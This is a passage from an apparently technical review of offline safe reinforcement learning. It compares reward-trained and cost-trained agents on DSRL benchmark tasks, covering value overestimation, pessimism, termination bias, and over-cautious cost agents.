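The other algorithm, SAC+BC, lets the policy propose actions that nobody recorded. It combines soft actor-critic (SAC), a method designed for agents that can practise, with behaviour cloning (BC), which is plain imitation. Fujimoto and Gu had earlier added the same kind of imitation penalty to a different algorithm. In each training step, SAC+BC takes a recorded state s and action a, lets the policy propose its own action ã, and adjusts the policy to increase

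$$Q^r(s,\tilde a)-\alpha\log\pi(\tilde a\mid s)-(\tilde a-a)^2.$$

The first term is the estimated reward value of the proposal. The second favours some randomness, and α sets how much. The third penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. For the cost agent, Chemingui and colleagues replace $Q^r$ with $-Q^c$ and change nothing else.

The penalty discourages unfamiliar actions but doesn't rule them out. Suppose an action is a single throttle setting between −1 and 1, the recorded driver chose 0, and the estimated value rises by k for each extra unit of throttle. If we ignore the randomness term, the policy maximises $k\tilde a-\tilde a^2$, which peaks at $\tilde a = k/2$. The policy moves only 0.1 away from the recorded action when k is 0.2, but goes to full throttle when k is 2 or more.

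So the units of reward again determine whether the penalty restrains the policy. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a running task, a good agent earns about 2.8 per step, for a value of about 280 with a discount factor of 0.99. The robot has six motors, each with a setting between −1 and 1, so the largest possible penalty is 24. As the objective is written, overestimating an action's value by 9% is enough to outweigh that maximum penalty.

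The policy also favors actions whose values are overestimated, as Xu, Zhan and Zhu point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Suppose that ten untested actions are all worth 5, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 4 too low, correct, or 4 too high. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or about 98%. The errors average zero, but the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which almost always seems to be worth 9.

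A common safeguard is to train two reward Q-functions and use the lower estimate, as Xu and colleagues do in their algorithm. They don't do this for cost, because the lower of two cost estimates tends to make an action look safer than it is. The safeguard helps less if both networks make the same mistake, which is plausible when they learn from the same data.

### Cost that buys reward and cost that buys nothing

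High cost can come from imitation. If the recorded agents earned high reward by driving through hazards, a reward agent that copies them also copies their cost. Results for behaviour cloning, which ignores both reward and cost, show how much of the cost the data alone can explain. On CarCircle1, the clone trained by Chemingui and colleagues has an average normalised cost of 5.67, or about 194 per episode if its cost is the same at every limit. Their IQL reward agent has a cost of 198, so favouring high-reward actions added almost no cost. On AntVelocity, the clone has a normalised reward of 0.98 and a cost of about 88, while the IQL reward agent has a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 209. The 2% gain in reward more than doubled the cost, but it still counts as an improvement under an objective that ignores cost.

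An agent can also incur high cost by choosing actions whose value it overestimates, and this may not increase its reward. On CarGoal1, the SAC+BC reward agent has a cost of 89 and a normalised reward of 0.06, while the IQL reward agent has a cost of 26 and a reward of 0.34. Chemingui and colleagues describe the SAC+BC result as a "reckless pursuit of rewards", but the agent got less than a fifth of IQL's reward at more than three times the cost. On PointGoal2, both reward agents have a cost of about 73, but IQL's reward is 0.49 and SAC+BC's is slightly below zero.

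Overestimation is the most likely explanation for these failures, but the scores don't prove it. A direct test would compare each agent's estimated values with the rewards it earned. The SAC+BC costs on these tasks are also all multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with each coming from 20 episodes of a single trained agent, so another training run could give quite different results. The effect of sharing part of the network between the reward agent and the cost agent does fit the explanation. With sharing, the SAC+BC reward agent earned more on 30 of the 38 tasks, but the IQL reward agent earned more on only 11. Chemingui and colleagues attribute the difference to IQL not querying unrecorded actions during training, so that its Q-functions stay the same with or without sharing.

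An agent can sometimes get more reward by behaving differently from the recorded data. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the SAC+BC reward agent has a normalised reward of 1.60, far above the best recorded episode, and a cost of 976 over 1,000 steps. The IQL agent stays near the data and has a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 188. Running faster than any recorded robot does increase the reward on this task, so the SAC+BC agent extrapolated correctly about reward.

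Better value estimates would stop an agent from incurring cost in pursuit of reward that doesn't exist, but it would still incur cost to get real reward. On a task like HalfCheetahVelocity, better estimates could raise its cost.

### Agents that can practise

Agents trained in the simulator can correct their estimates through practice. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, report scores on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks for SAC trained in the simulator with no constraint, and for people who controlled the robots by keyboard and tried to avoid all cost. The table compares both with the offline reward agents of Chemingui and colleagues. Each cell gives the unscaled reward and then the unscaled cost per episode. The two studies may have used slightly different versions of the tasks, so only large differences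 mean much.

| Task | SAC with practice | Offline SAC+BC | Offline IQL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 49 | 19.1 / 50 | 17.2 / 27 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 / 392 | 41.7 / 172 | 45.5 / 199 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 / 299 | 4.4 / 277 | 3.0 / 44 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 / 245 | 0.2 / 140 | 1.8 / 29 | 7.5 / 0 |

Practice didn't make SAC careful. On PointCircle2 it has by far the highest reward in the table and by far the highest cost.

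On CarButton1, where the car must reach and press the right buttons, the offline SAC+BC agent incurs nearly the same cost as the practising agent but earns less than a quarter of its reward. This is consistent with the agent pursuing reward that it wrongly expects. The offline IQL agent incurs about a seventh of the practising agent's cost and earns even less reward than SAC+BC.

The human scores show that agents that practise in the environment also incur unnecessary cost. On CarPush2, people earned five times SAC's reward without any cost, so most of SAC's cost of 245 can't have been necessary to do the task well. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained PPO with two sets of parameters, and it did worse than people on CarButton1, with a reward of 11.7 and a cost of 432 or 460. An agent that hasn't mastered a task may wander through hazards simply because nothing in its training discourages it.

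In all four tasks, the IQL reward agent's cost is about two to nine times lower than the practising SAC agent's. The IQL agent copies recorded actions, and DSRL's recordings come from agents that were training under cost limits. So an offline agent can learn caution from the data as well as recklessness.

### The survival instinct

An offline agent trained on reward alone might still be safe if it stays close to its data and the data contain nothing unsafe. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this. The "survival instinct" is a pessimistic algorithm's tendency to prefer policies that remain within the recorded states and actions over the long run.

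A pessimistic agent can subtract from each action's value an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is how often the action appears in the data for that state. An action recorded 100 times loses a tenth as much as an action recorded once. The agent also avoids familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states, because the low values in those states lower the values of the actions leading to them. A clone copies recorded actions without estimating their later consequences. If the people collecting the data stopped some episodes just before an accident, a clone can follow the recorded actions to the point where the recording ends and have no guidance beyond it.

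Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves an implicit constrained problem. In this problem, the cost is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 otherwise, and the cost limit is zero. The proof relies on the algorithm doing nearly as well as possible under many reward functions that agree on the recorded data but differ elsewhere. One of these is the recorded reward minus a large multiplier λ times this cost. The algorithm therefore behaves as if a Lagrange multiplier penalized leaving the data.

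If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever reward it was trained on. This theorem doesn't apply to an agent trained on reward alone with the full DSRL data. In CarGoal1, crossing a hazard doesn't end the episode, so the recordings include many crossings, and an agent can drive through hazards while staying within the data.

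Experiments on the ordinary hopper task, which has no cost signal, show how strong the effect can be. Researchers trained ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, on medium-quality recordings with either the true rewards or deliberately wrong ones. The recorded behaviour scores 44, and an agent trained to imitate it scores 53. ATAC scores 85 with the true reward, 94 with every reward set to zero, and 92 with every reward reversed in sign. The agent with reversed rewards stays upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recordings. A fall ends the episode, so longer recordings show better behaviour, and an agent that avoids states where the data runs out also avoids falling. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, training with the wrong rewards mostly gave scores no better than imitation did.

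To test safety directly, Li and colleagues took 16 of DSRL's Safety-Gymnasium datasets, deleted every step with a non-zero cost, and trained ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, on the rewards in the remaining data. They counted an agent as safe if its cost was at most 34.29, the highest constant cost that counts as safe under DSRL's averaging. ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best constrained algorithm for each task, among those Liu and colleagues had benchmarked, was safe on 7.

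That is a good result for such a simple method, but the researchers did use costs outside the training loss. They used them to filter the data and then to choose among four strengths of pessimism, preferring settings whose agents were safe in the simulator. They report no run of ATAC or PSPI on the unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much the filter helped.

Both algorithms fail on all four circle tasks, with costs 2.4 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, because other algorithms struggle with them too. But one constrained algorithm is safe on PointCircle1 and earns more reward than either of theirs. On CarCircle1, ATAC has a normalised cost of 5.51 after filtering, while the IQL reward agent trained on all the data has a cost of about 5.77 on the same scale. Filtering may fail here because the robot moves continuously,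 so deleting the costly steps leaves no obvious gap at the safety boundary. A network trained on states just inside the boundary may assign similar values to states just outside it.

Filtering aims for zero cost even when the limit allows some. Xu and colleagues argue that discarding unsafe recordings also leads to worse policies because it removes many high-reward steps. The safety experiment gives mixed evidence. Compared with the best constrained algorithm, ATAC earns less reward on PointGoal1 (0.58 against 0.71) and slightly more on CarGoal1 (0.50 against 0.47).

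Li and colleagues' proof of the survival instinct doesn't cover IQL or SAC+BC. When they tested IQL on the hopper with every reward set to zero, it scored 53, the same as the clone. This is because, without rewards, every advantage is zero and every recorded action gets a weight of 1, which reduces IQL to plain imitation. Trained only on safe recordings, IQL would copy safe actions, but it would lack the foresight that kept ATAC's hopper upright.

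## Why does an agent trained only to avoid cost give up the task?

An agent trained only to avoid cost receives no reward for doing the task. Progress affects its objective only by changing the cost, and it usually raises the cost because the way to the goal may lead past hazards.

Reward also varies more than cost. It can go up or down at almost every step, so an agent trained on reward can nearly always do better by moving than by standing still. Cost can't fall below zero, and it is often zero already. On DSRL's velocity tasks, every speed below the limit has the same cost, so an agent trained only on cost has no reason to run rather than lie on the floor. Inaction is usually among the lowest-cost options on these benchmarks because cost comes from crossing hazards, speeding or hitting things, all of which require moving. This would not hold if standing still were dangerous, as it is for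 a car on a railway crossing.

Cost can also push an agent away from the task before it has learned to do the task safely. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) illustrates this with a small problem in which the agent must enter a second state to earn its reward. In that state, one action is safe and another may incur cost. If the agent enters with probability p and then picks the risky action with probability q, its expected cost is proportional to pq. The best policy always enters and never picks the risky action. But raising p raises the cost as long as q is above zero, so an agent trained only to reduce cost never raises p. If p starts at 0.3, the agent never earns more than 30% of the available reward.

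Agents that do receive a reward can fail in a similar way. In an experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), agents learned from penalties for early failures to avoid water, but they did not learn to complete the task.

### What the trained cost agents did

Chemingui and colleagues report the average reward, cost and episode length of each agent they trained. The table lists these in that order for six tasks, and it includes the SAC+BC reward agents because some failed in similar ways.

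| Task | SAC+BC cost agent | SAC+BC reward agent | IQL cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive EasySparse | −4.2 / 0 / 1,000 | −4.2 / 1 / 16 | 115 / 3.2 / 782 |
| MetaDrive EasyMean | −4.3 / 1 / 18 | 6.0 / 3.3 / 39 | 35 / 3.1 / 172 |
| HopperVelocity | 29 / 0 / 25 | 753 / 189 / 199 | 698 / 1.2 / 593 |
| Walker2dVelocity | −5.8 / 0 / 7 | 182 / 15 / 89 | 2,683 / 3.0 / 1,000 |
| AntVelocity | −1,902 / 0 / 1,000 | −2,319 / 0 / 1,000 | 2,504 / 0.2 / 1,000 |
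| CarGoal1 | −3.9 / 0 / 1,000 | 2.2 / 89 / 1,000 | 11.8 / 9.4 / 1,000 |

The SAC+BC cost agents were mostly good at avoiding cost, and their average cost was exactly zero on 22 of the 38 tasks. The paper doesn't describe how the agents moved, so any account of their movement is an inference from these numbers.

On EasySparse, the cost agent's car lasted all 1,000 steps with a reward of −4.16 and no cost. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* says the simulator rewards movement along the lane towards the destination, so a car that drove any significant distance would have earned far more. The cost agent's car probably stood still or rolled back a little.

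On EasyMean, the episode ended after 18 steps at a cost of 1. MetaDrive ends an episode when the car leaves the road, and the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, lists final penalties for leaving the road and for crashing. A total reward of −4.30 is consistent with a car that drove a few metres and then left the road or crashed. Seven of the nine MetaDrive cost agents had a cost of exactly 1 and short episodes, averaging 18 to 311 steps. Because the strictest cost limit usually set in MetaDrive is 10, a car that crashes at the start of every episode would count as safe on the benchmark.

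The walker's episodes ended after 7 steps and the hopper's after about 25, most likely because both robots fell over before they could reach the speed limit.

The ant, and the car in CarGoal1, seem not to have stood still. The ant lost about 1.9 points of reward per step, but standing still should earn about zero. It may have moved backwards, or lost reward to the penalty for motor effort that such simulated robots often incur. In CarGoal1 the reward measures distance gained on the goal, so a negative total suggests that the car ended up farther from the goal than it started. The car can avoid cost by driving away from the hazards and staying away, just as it can by parking.

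Not all of this is due to the cost signal. The ant's reward agent also had zero cost and did even worse than its cost agent, so SAC+BC probably failed on that task. In MetaDrive, the reward agents had very short episodes too. The walker and the hopper are better evidence of the cost signal's effect, because their reward agents stayed upright about 13 and 8 times as long as their cost agents, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

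Indifference between zero-cost actions can't fully explain these results either. If SAC+BC had estimated the same cost for every slow action, the cost term would not have affected its choice among them, and the imitation penalty would have kept the agent close to the recorded robots, most of which were running. SAC+BC must therefore have estimated lower costs for actions unlike the recorded ones.

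One plausible cause is that the network extended a real trend too far. Suppose the recordings contain throttle settings of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with later costs of 0, 20 and 40. A network that continues the straight line predicts a cost of −40 at zero throttle and −120 in full reverse. The true cost is zero at both settings, but the SAC+BC objective doesn't prevent negative estimates. Going from 0.5 to full reverse adds an imitation penalty of only 2.25, so the agent reverses. This would explain why some cost agents seem to have moved backwards, but testing it would require the agents' cost estimates, which the paper doesn't report.

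A cost agent doesn't always give up the task. On PointCircle2, the SAC+BC cost agent had a normalised reward of 0.44 at zero cost.

### Ending the episode to stop the cost

Cost accumulates only while an episode runs, so an agent can sometimes save cost by ending it. Suppose n steps remain, continuing costs q per step on average, and ending the episode costs $c_{\text{end}}$ once. Ending is cheaper if

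$$c_{\text{end}}<qn.$$

A MetaDrive car that has driven for 18 steps has 982 left. At an average cost of 0.02 per step, driving on would cost about 20, while a crash costs 1. Crashing isn't the best policy, because parking would cost nothing, but an agent that overestimates the cost of staying on the road can still rate crashing best. For the hopper, a fall costs nothing, so falling ties with the best possible policy.

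Estimation errors may also make the agent more likely to end the episode. The training target for an action that ends the episode is just the cost of that step, because nothing follows it. For any other action, the target includes an estimate of later cost, which may be too high.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this problem termination bias. The agent ends an episode as soon as possible because every further step brings a negative reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues had traced the problem to a convention in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many such algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends, and zero is the best the agent can get if every step before the end has a negative reward.

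An agent trained only to avoid cost maximises the negative of cost, which is never above zero, so quitting early can be a correct solution to the problem it was given. An imitation learner can face a similar incentive, but quitting early is a mistake if the expert it imitates kept going. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test of both cases, in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or exit early. It should exit at once if each step earns −1 and stay if each step earns +1.

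The same incentive can lead training to a poor policy even when a better one exists. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines a pendulum that a controller must keep upright. An episode ends early if the pendulum tips too far. When training minimised cost, this rule created a new local optimum, a policy that small adjustments can't improve. Under that policy, the controller tipped the pendulum over to stop the cost. The paper suggests adding a penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step the episode continues.

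A penalty for ending the episode works if it raises $c_{\text{end}}$ above $qn$, so it must be larger when more of the episode remains. A survival bonus can cause the opposite problem. Kostrikov and colleagues show that an agent whose reward is always positive may move in circles to collect more of it instead of finishing the task. In MetaDrive, a survival bonus could make parking more attractive than reaching the destination.

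Giving every episode a fixed length also stops the agent from avoiding cost by ending the episode early, but only if a failure continues to incur cost. If a fallen robot lies on the floor at zero cost until time runs out, falling costs no more than before. Kostrikov and colleagues extend the episode with an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and they learn a reward for being there. For an agent trained to avoid cost, a designer could instead assign a fixed cost to each step in that state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 0.02 per step adds about 2 to the cost of ending the episode. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the absorbing-state method turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires changes to the simulator's interface.

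A pessimistic algorithm can do the opposite and penalize endings. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, such an algorithm gives a recording that breaks off a lower value than the worst possible return from one that continues. This helps explain why their hopper stayed upright with every reward set to zero, while the SAC+BC cost agent's hopper lasted only 25 steps.

None of these changes gives a cost agent an incentive to do the task. In CarGoal1, where episodes always last 1,000 steps, the SAC+BC cost agent still made no progress.

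### Why IQL cost agents are milder

An IQL cost agent learns by copying recorded actions, giving more weight to those that lead to less cost. With the setting Chemingui and colleagues used, an action whose later cost is one unit below the usual level for that state gets about 20 times the weight of a typical action. If all the recorded actions lead to the same cost, the agent simply imitates the data.

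When several actions have the same cost, the data therefore often determine which one the agent takes. The recorded robots were trying to earn reward, so an agent that copies their lower-cost behaviour still runs or drives. On AntVelocity, the IQL cost agent had a normalised reward of 0.84 at a cost of 0.20, and its walker stayed up for all 1,000 steps.

The IQL agent was still more cautious than it had to be on AntVelocity. Liu and colleagues got a reward of 0.98 at a normalised cost of 0.29 by imitating only the recorded episodes that met the cost limit. IQL may have favoured slower running because a robot that is gaining speed is more likely to exceed the threshold later.

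The effect depends on what the recordings contain. On CarCircle, a Bullet-Safety-Gym task, both cost agents had zero cost, but IQL's normalised reward was only 0.05, compared with 0.31 for SAC+BC. Copying low-cost behaviour earns little reward if the lowest-cost recorded episodes earned little. It also does not always keep cost low. On SwimmerVelocity, the IQL cost agent had a cost of 75, while the SAC+BC cost agent had zero cost.

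### When caution is justified

Low reward alone doesn't show that an agent is too cautious, because the limit may rule out anything better. Let $J_R^*(x)$ be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most x. For a policy π that meets the limit κ, the reward it gives up has two parts:

$$J_R^*(\kappa)-J_R(\pi)=\underbrace{J_R^*(\kappa)-J_R^*(J_C(\pi))}_{\text{unused allowance}}+\underbrace{J_R^*(J_C(\pi))-J_R(\pi)}_{\text{waste}}.$$

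The first part, unused allowance, is what the agent could gain by using the rest of its cost allowance. The second, waste, is what it could gain at no extra cost. In the four-route example, with a cost limit of 2, a car that waits earns 0. The slow route would earn 3 at the same cost, and the detour would earn 8 within the limit, so the car gives up 3 points through waste and 5 through unused allowance. If the limit were zero, the car would have no unused allowance but would still give up the 3 points.

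In the SAC+BC experiments, Chemingui and colleagues trained the walker's cost agent both separately and with part of its network shared with the reward agent. The shared version earned a reward of 2,688 at zero cost, while the separate version earned −5.8. The separate agent therefore wasted at least 2,694 points of reward. By the same comparison, the separate agent on AntVelocity wasted at least 3,950 points.

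Across the benchmark, sharing raised the SAC+BC cost agent's reward on 34 of the 38 tasks, but some of that gain came with higher cost. On CarGoal1, reward rose from −3.9 to 13.1 while cost rose from 0 to 21.5, which put the shared agent just above the strictest usual limit of 20, while the separate agent stayed within it.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a cost limit above zero makes no sense when any violation would be a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. Even then, an agent can be too cautious. They compared their algorithm, SB-TRPO, with C-TRPO, which switches to reducing cost alone whenever its policy breaks the limit. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cut in cost, which leaves room to improve reward. On HopperVelocity, with a limit of zero, both algorithms had no cost in essentially every episode, but C-TRPO earned a reward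 of 4.2, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO.

On CarGoal2, a harder version of CarGoal1, whether C-TRPO or SB-TRPO is better depends on the cost limit. C-TRPO had no cost in 89% of its episodes, compared with 66% for SB-TRPO, but its average reward was −2.1, compared with 2.1. If each violation meant an injury, C-TRPO would be better, and leaving the car parked away from the hazards would be better still. Under a limit of 20, SB-TRPO would be better because its average cost was 18, and C-TRPO would be too cautious.

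Stopping is also right when no useful policy meets the limit, or when an agent has used up its allowance and any further progress would add cost. Showing that no such policy exists is harder, because an algorithm may have failed to find one. SB-TRPO earned a reward of only 0.5 on CarPush2, at a cost of 14, although people have earned 7.5 there at zero cost. An agent that doesn't push the box may be doing the best it can with its limited skill, but the task doesn't require it to stop.

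The order of training may affect whether an agent gives up the task. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, includes versions with hard constraints, such as one where an agent that picks up too many weapons loses all of them. In these versions, two algorithms trained on both reward and cost became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. The paper suggests starting with a generous cost limit and gradually lowering it to zero, so that the agent can learn the task before it has to avoid all cost.

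## How far apart do the two agents end up on benchmark tasks?

The two agents usually end up far apart on cost. The gap in reward varies much more, from zero to more than the full width of the normalised scale. Averaged over the 38 DSRL tasks, Chemingui and colleagues' IQL reward agents have a normalised reward of 0.59 and a cost of 83 per episode. Their IQL cost agents have a reward of 0.27 and a cost of 11, which is a little under half the reward and about a seventh of the cost.

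These scores are the baselines in an experiment that tested whether a reward agent and a cost agent do better when they share part of a network. For each task, the researchers trained a separate reward agent and cost agent with each of their two algorithms. They list the same network size and discount factor for all tasks, with 100,000 training steps in two of the suites and 200,000 in MetaDrive. Each trained agent then chose every action itself in the simulator.

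Costs in this section are raw totals per episode, not normalised, so a cost of 83 is about four times a limit of 20 but just above a limit of 80. Rewards are normalised unless stated otherwise. In table entries with two numbers, the first is the normalised reward and the second is the raw cost.

### CarGoal1

| Algorithm | Reward agent | Cost agent |
|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | 0.06 / 89.15 | −0.10 / 0 |
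| IQL | 0.34 / 26.05 | 0.30 / 9.35 |

Chemingui and colleagues use CarGoal1 to illustrate the two extremes. The SAC+BC agents' costs fit that description, but their rewards are close because neither agent can do the task.

The IQL agents are close together on both measures. The cost agent earned a raw reward of 11.8 per episode and the reward agent earned 13.7, so the cost agent kept 87% of the reward at 36% of the cost. The gap in reward is small compared with how far both agents are from a skilled one. The PPO agent that practised on this task in the simulator earned 32.6.

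On CarGoal1, IQL's cost agent also beat SAC+BC's reward agent on both objectives. It earned about five times the raw reward at roughly a tenth of the cost, although its training ignored reward entirely. The same thing happened on 15 of the 38 tasks. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than whether an agent is trained on reward or cost, and we may learn little about a task from a wide gap between two SAC+BC agents.

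### Four patterns among the IQL agents

The IQL agents' results are more informative about how reward and cost conflict, because most of these agents learned something useful. The results fall into four patterns.

| Pattern | Task | Reward agent | Cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large conflict | BallRun | 1.19 / 92.33 | 0.11 / 0 |
| Large conflict | MetaDrive EasySparse | 0.96 / 69.40 | 0.23 / 3.17 |
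| Small sacrifice | AntVelocity | 1.00 / 208.55 | 0.84 / 0.20 |
| Small sacrifice | CarPush2 | 0.12 / 28.52 | 0.04 / 15.00 |
| No sacrifice | HopperVelocity | 0.34 / 145.85 | 0.35 / 1.20 |
| Cost agent costlier | SwimmerVelocity | 0.20 / 56.58 | 0.33 / 75.28 |
| Cost agent costlier | DroneRun | 0.61 / 22.83 | 0.45 / 38.65 |

**Large conflict.** On 21 tasks, the cost agent has lower cost but earns at least 0.25 less normalised reward than the reward agent. These are all nine MetaDrive tasks, all eight tasks in which a robot circles, BallRun, AntRun and the two PointGoal tasks. The most extreme is BallRun, where the reward agent incurs almost one unit of cost per step over 100 steps, while the cost agent incurs none but earns 1.08 less reward.

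The gap can overstate how much reward an agent must lose to avoid cost. On BallRun, SAC+BC's cost agent also had zero cost but earned a reward of 0.28, so at least 0.17 of IQL's gap there was unnecessary. On PointCircle1, IQL's cost agent earned 0.21 at a cost of 15.6, while SAC+BC's earned 0.52 at a cost of 10.4. At least 0.31 of the 0.53 gap between the IQL agents on that task was therefore not needed to avoid cost.

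In MetaDrive, the reward gap between the two agents averages 0.60 on easy roads, 0.34 on medium roads and 0.30 on hard roads. The gap is narrower on hard roads because the reward agents earn much less there than on easy roads, while the cost agents earn about the same (0.13 against 0.15).

Fourteen tasks fall into the **small sacrifice** group, where the cost agent has lower cost and loses at most 0.18 of reward. The label fits AntVelocity, HalfCheetahVelocity, Walker2dVelocity and CarRun well, because the cost agents there keep about 85% of the reward agents' normalised reward. On the three velocity tasks, they also reduce cost from around 200 to 3 or less.

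The trade-off between reward and cost therefore differs greatly between BallRun and AntVelocity. Going from the cost agent to the reward agent on BallRun adds 0.1 of reward for every 8.5 units of cost. On AntVelocity, the same gain takes about 130 units. These figures are averages along the line between the two agents, and a better agent could gain more reward for the same cost, but they show why a modest cost allowance adds more reward on BallRun than on AntVelocity.

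The remaining ten tasks in this group are the button and push tasks and the two CarGoal tasks. The cost agents' loss of reward on these tasks is small in absolute terms, mainly because the reward agents earn little themselves, with normalised rewards between −0.02 and 0.34. On CarPush2 the cost agent gives up only 0.08, but that is about two-thirds of what the reward agent earned. The cost agent kept more than three-quarters of the raw reward on only two of the ten tasks, CarGoal1 and PointPush2.

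On HopperVelocity, the two agents earned practically the same reward, but the reward agent incurred about 120 times the cost. The cost agent earned less per step but made up for it because its hopper ran for three times as many steps before the episode ended. Speed and reward may still conflict on this task, because the reward agent was poor at earning reward. In the same paper, an agent that simply imitated the recordings had a reward of 0.54, more than either of these two. The reward agent's score is therefore a poor measure of how much reward the cost agent gave up.

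On DroneRun and SwimmerVelocity, the cost agent incurs more cost than the reward agent. It also earns less reward on DroneRun, but it earns more on SwimmerVelocity, where each agent therefore does worse than the other at its own objective. A policy that minimised cost could not have a higher cost than another available policy, so at least the two cost agents must have failed to learn what they were trained for. Chance differences between training runs could also produce such a reversal, and the evidence on run-to-run variation, discussed below, makes that plausible for both tasks.

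### The three suites compared

If the reward agent is reckless and the cost agent is cautious, the reward agent should have both higher reward and higher cost. With IQL, this holds on 35 of the 38 tasks, all except HopperVelocity, SwimmerVelocity and DroneRun. With SAC+BC, it holds on 28. The table gives the average scores for each suite and the number of tasks that follow the expected order.

| Suite | IQL reward agent | IQL cost agent | IQL, expected order | SAC+BC reward agent | SAC+BC cost agent | SAC+BC, expected order |
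|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.44 / 102 | 0.27 / 15 | 19 of 21 | 0.22 / 152 | −0.08 / 2.8 | 18 of 21 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.93 / 82 | 0.33 / 6.8 | 7 of 8 | 0.57 / 62 | 0.08 / 4.6 | 6 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.65 / 39 | 0.24 / 6.8 | 9 of 9 | −0.05 / 2.0 | −0.05 / 0.8 | 4 of 9 |

The reward gap with IQL is widest in Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.60) and narrowest in Safety-Gymnasium (0.17). The Safety-Gymnasium average combines the velocity tasks, where both agents do well, with the button and push tasks, where neither does.

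The cost totals also depend on episode length. The Bullet-Safety-Gym reward agents incur less cost per episode than the Safety-Gymnasium ones, but their episodes are much shorter. Measured per step, the IQL agents are most reckless in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where their cost is about 0.33, compared with 0.12 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.06 in MetaDrive.

The cost agents' average rewards vary much less, at 0.27, 0.33 and 0.24, so most of the difference between the suites comes from how much reward the reward agents earn.

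### SAC+BC: large successes and many failures

A single task, HalfCheetahVelocity, raises SAC+BC's average cost in Safety-Gymnasium from about 110 to 152. The reward agent for that task has a reward of 1.60, the highest in the whole experiment, and a cost of 975.70, more than three times that of any other agent.

On AntVelocity, another running task, the SAC+BC reward agent earned less reward than the cost agent (−0.78 versus −0.64). IQL's reward agents scored 1.00 on both tasks.

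Most of the SAC+BC reward agents failed. Of the 38, 23 have a normalised reward below 0.1, compared with two of the IQL reward agents. On seven tasks, the SAC+BC reward agent earned less reward than the cost agent, though on EasySparse the difference was only 0.01 points of raw reward. Five of the seven are in MetaDrive, where most episodes ended early whether the agent learned from reward or cost, so the table's four out of nine for MetaDrive looks more like chance than a trade-off.

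Three of the ten exceptions to the expected order are ties at zero cost: AntVelocity, CarPush1 and AntRun. DroneCircle is the only task on which SAC+BC's cost agent had the higher cost, 36.95 against 13.35. The cost agent's drone flew more than twice as long before the episode ended, so the two agents incurred similar costs per step.

SAC+BC's reward agent earned more reward than IQL's on eight tasks, and its cost was higher on all eight. On CarRun, for example, IQL's reward agent earned a reward of 0.97 at a cost of 9, while SAC+BC's earned 1.01 at a cost of 79, about twice the highest cost in the recordings.

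### How reckless the agents are depends on the limit

Whether a gap in cost matters in practice depends on the cost limit. The next table shows the number of tasks on which each agent stays within the strictest and loosest of the usual limits (20 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, 10 and 40 elsewhere). The middle column uses DSRL's averaged score, which these agents pass if their cost is at most about 34.3 in Safety-Gymnasium or 17.1 elsewhere.

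| Agent | Strictest limit | Averaged score | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL reward agent | 2 of 38 | 7 of 38 | 21 of 38 |
| IQL cost agent | 31 of 38 | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| SAC+BC reward agent | 13 of 38 | 17 of 38 | 21 of 38 |
| SAC+BC cost agent | 36 of 38 | 37 of 38 | 38 of 38 |

Under the loosest cost limits, more than half of the IQL reward agents are safe, including those on six of the nine MetaDrive tasks, even though they were trained without regard to cost. Under the strictest limits, only the reward agents on CarPush1 and CarRun are safe.

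The cost agents don't always pass either. At the strictest limits, seven IQL cost agents fail, including those on CarCircle1 and CarCircle2. The cost agents on these two tasks have costs of about 38, which is nearly twice the limit but far below the reward agents' costs of 198 and 271.

At the strictest limits, 13 SAC+BC reward agents pass, compared with 2 for IQL, but none of the 13 has a normalised reward above 0.05. Nine of them are MetaDrive agents that barely drove, and the other four are the ant in AntVelocity, the walker, the car on CarPush1 and the ant on AntRun. Pass counts alone would therefore make SAC+BC look more careful than IQL, when it is the weaker algorithm.

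### How far to trust the numbers

Chemingui and colleagues report no spread for any of these scores, such as a standard deviation across training runs. The IQL scores fit the benchmark's usual design of three random seeds with 20 episodes each. Outside MetaDrive, every IQL cost matches a multiple of 1/60, as expected when whole-number costs are averaged over 60 episodes.

The SAC+BC costs in the same two suites are all multiples of 0.05, as a single training run would produce. An average over 60 episodes would be a multiple of 0.05 by chance only about one time in three, yet all 35 non-zero costs are. MetaDrive's costs aren't whole numbers, but its episode lengths are, and the average lengths for SAC+BC are also multiples of 0.05.

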